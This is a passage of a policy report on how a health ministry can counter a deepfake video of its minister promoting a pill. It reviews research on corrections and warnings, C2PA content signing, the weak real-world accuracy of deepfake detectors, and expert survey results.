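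In the second experiment, another group read a 77-word correction after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found the arguments misleading and summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced the article's influence by about a third of the normal spread in people's answers (*d* = 0.36). The advance warning had a smaller effect (*d* = 0.25) that could have been due to chance. The difference between the two effects could also easily have been due to chance, so the experiment does not show that correcting works better than warning.

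Judging by Spearing and colleagues' test statistics, the correction removed about 43% of the article's effect, the warning 30% and the two together 75%. Participants who received both the warning and the correction gave answers statistically indistinguishable from the control group's, and the researchers conclude that the combination eliminated the article's influence. That slightly overstates the result, because with about 100 people in each group, the study could not reliably detect an effect as small as the remaining quarter.

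The researchers suggest that the warning alone failed because readers knew too little economics to see what was wrong with the article. Most patients know as little about blood-pressure drugs, which is another reason for the ministry to explain what is wrong with the pill.

### How far this applies to a minister on video

An economic argument can persuade people whoever wrote it. The advertisement in the test case depends on people believing that the minister made the recommendation, so a convincing denial should reduce its influence more than discrediting the source of an economic argument would. However, the researchers could discredit AI as a source, while a deepfake appears to come from the minister, so the ministry can only discredit the seller.

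Experiments with video give the denial some support. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) report three, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In the first two, a fictional local official appeared to admit taking a bribe. Some participants first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". In the second experiment, people rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty). The average rating was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with one, and −0.29 among people who watched a version in which noise hid the confession. The warning therefore removed roughly 60% of the fake's effect.

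Some people relied on the video even when they knew it was fake. In the first experiment, 75 participants saw the deepfake with a warning. Of these, 52 accepted that it was fake, but 28 of those 52 still judged the official guilty because of what he seemed to say. The groups were small. The official was also fictional, so participants had little else to go on and may have treated the confession as part of the story. A real minister has a public record that contradicts the fake.

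*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, reached a similar result. Its two experiments, with 1,250 UK adults each, used a deepfake of a witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. Warned participants believed the accusation less than unwarned ones, but more than people who never saw the video. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness as either a respected local doctor or a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The warning reduced belief more when the witness was the doctor, which is mildly encouraging for trusted officials, though this was partly because people had believed her more to begin with.

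Even telling people the right answer about a video has a limited effect. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), participants judged a set of videos, received feedback on each and judged the same videos again. Their accuracy rose only from 63% to 68% on one set and from 60% to 68% on another.

None of these experiments tested a denial by the person impersonated, a fake endorsement of a medicine or what participants believed weeks later. Clark, Spearing and their colleagues showed their warnings before the video, which a platform can do but a ministry usually cannot. In both the text and video experiments, corrections helped but left some people influenced. These results cannot predict how many patients would still buy the pill. A ministry should therefore repeat its correction and use doctors to find the patients it missed.

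### Signing genuine videos

An agency can also make its genuine videos easier to verify. The main standard for this is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When a health ministry finishes a video, its software writes a record of where the video came from and how staff edited it, ties the record to the file and signs it with a secret digital key. A certificate links the key to the ministry. Anyone with suitable software can then check who signed the video and whether its content has changed since, for example because a forger replaced the minister's speech.

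The US embassy in Guinea adopted digital signing after deepfakes of the French ambassador and Guinean political leaders circulated there (Content Authenticity Initiative, *How the U.S. Embassy in Guinea fights misinformation with digital watermarks*). The embassy also puts invisible watermarks in its images. The US National Security Agency and foreign partners published guidance on Content Credentials in January 2025 (Edwards, 2025, *NSA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Content Credentials*). C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes a public list of products that have passed an assessment, from which a ministry can choose its software.

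The weakness is that anyone can remove the record, deliberately or by accident. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip it. A missing signature is therefore very weak evidence today that a video is fake. If half the videos of a minister on a platform are fake, and only a tenth of the genuine ones still carry a signature when they reach a viewer, an unsigned video has a 53% chance of being fake, barely higher than the 50% before the viewer checked. If 95% of the genuine videos kept their signatures, the chance would be 95%.

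*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, recommends combining the signed record with an invisible watermark. If uploading the file removes the record, software can read an identifier in the watermark and retrieve a stored copy. The report also stresses that a valid signature does not show that the content is true, since viewers still have to decide whether they trust the signer. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) adds that the standard leaves some parts of a file unchecked and that its promoters have sometimes overstated what it can do.

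A ministry should not tell people that every unsigned video of the minister is fake. That would discredit genuine news footage and let a dishonest minister dismiss a whistleblower's recording, which the ministry would never have signed. For now, signing mainly helps journalists, hospitals and platforms that check signatures.

### Automatic detection outside the laboratory

Software that looks for signs of AI performs far worse on social media videos than on laboratory collections. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, tested 18 research detectors on 10,000 videos, which they had compressed as platforms such as TikTok and WhatsApp do. With each detector set to wrongly flag 1% of real videos, the best caught 14% of the fakes. If 1,000 of a million advertisements were fake, that detector would catch about 140 of them and wrongly flag almost 10,000 genuine ones.

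Compression reduced accuracy because it erases the faint traces that some detectors rely on. New generators and unfamiliar subjects also reduced accuracy, even before any compression. People did no better than the detectors. The 225 volunteers who judged 22 of the clips were right 55% of the time, the same score they would have got by calling every clip fake, and the AI specialists among them were no more accurate than the students.

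*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports similar results for seven older-style detectors. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, they caught on average between 3% and 8% of the fakes, depending on the generator. Flagging 5% of all videos at random would have done about as well.

Most of those videos show general scenes, but detectors also struggle with faces. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, found that detectors with 99% accuracy on a standard laboratory collection were only 68% accurate on real-world deepfakes. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested three commercial tools on 173 political videos from social media, and the tools were right on 77%, 75% and 45% of them. Labeling every video fake would have been right on 82%. The companies may have improved their tools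 since that test in September 2025, but The New York Times' own tests, published in March 2026 in *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*, still suggested that detectors could support a suspicion but not settle it.

A ministry rarely needs a detector to find out whether its own minister made a video, because it can ask the minister. It should not cite a detector's score in public. In spring 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ran 15 authentic news photographs through five detection tools, which misidentified them as AI-generated 13% of the time. If an agency relies on such tools, critics could use them to challenge its genuine photographs.

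### What experts recommend

Loth and colleagues surveyed 54 experts on AI disinformation between July 2025 and March 2026. Asked to rate threats from 1 to 7, the experts rated deepfake video highest in politics (6.31) but AI-written text highest in health (5.80, against 5.13 for video). The researchers therefore suggest concentrating on proof of origin for political videos, and on labelling and medical fact-checking for health text. A deepfake video of a health minister requires both responses, because it uses a politician's authority to make a medical claim.

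The experts agreed less on which remedy should come first. Of five remedies, government regulation received 30% of the votes for most effective and 15% for least effective, while media literacy received 26% and 24%. Average effectiveness ratings were close, from 5.24 out of 7 for regulation to 4.57 for technical detection. Corrections were not among the five options, so the survey did not measure how experts would rank a ministry's denial against them. A third of the experts noted that public-awareness tools mostly reach people who are already confident with technology.

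Loth and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Only 12% of the people they contacted replied, no respondents were based in Africa or Latin America, and the margins of error for the four kinds of health threat overlap. The published breakdown of respondents' jobs has no category for public health.

### Whether warnings make people doubt genuine messages

An agency that keeps warning about fakes might teach people to distrust its real announcements. The evidence of this is clearest for general warnings. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, participants who read only that deepfakes exist and then watched a genuine recording of the confession rated the official's guilt at 1.49, compared with 2.18 among those who had read no warning. However, the warned participants were not significantly more likely to think the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using general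 warnings at all.

Specific warnings can also spread doubt. In Spearing and colleagues' 2026 experiment, people who had read that the witness was a deepfake also trusted the accompanying voiceover less. Even without a warning, many participants in the three studies in *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) could not tell whether unaltered videos were genuine, and participants who thought they had spotted an alteration found the video less credible.

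Better-designed advice may avoid the problem. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), short tips about particular visual flaws helped people recognise deepfake images without making them more suspicious of real ones. The feedback in *Fooling the Mind Twice* also left the rate of false alarms largely unchanged. But tips about visual flaws go out of date, and judging an image in an experiment is different from deciding whether to believe a health ministry.

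None of these studies repeated its warnings over months or measured whether people ignored a real health alert. Until a study does, an agency should name the specific fake in each warning and direct people to its list of official channels. It could also check cheaply whether its warnings make people doubt genuine videos, by showing a sample of residents a real agency video before and after a warning campaign and counting how many call it fake.
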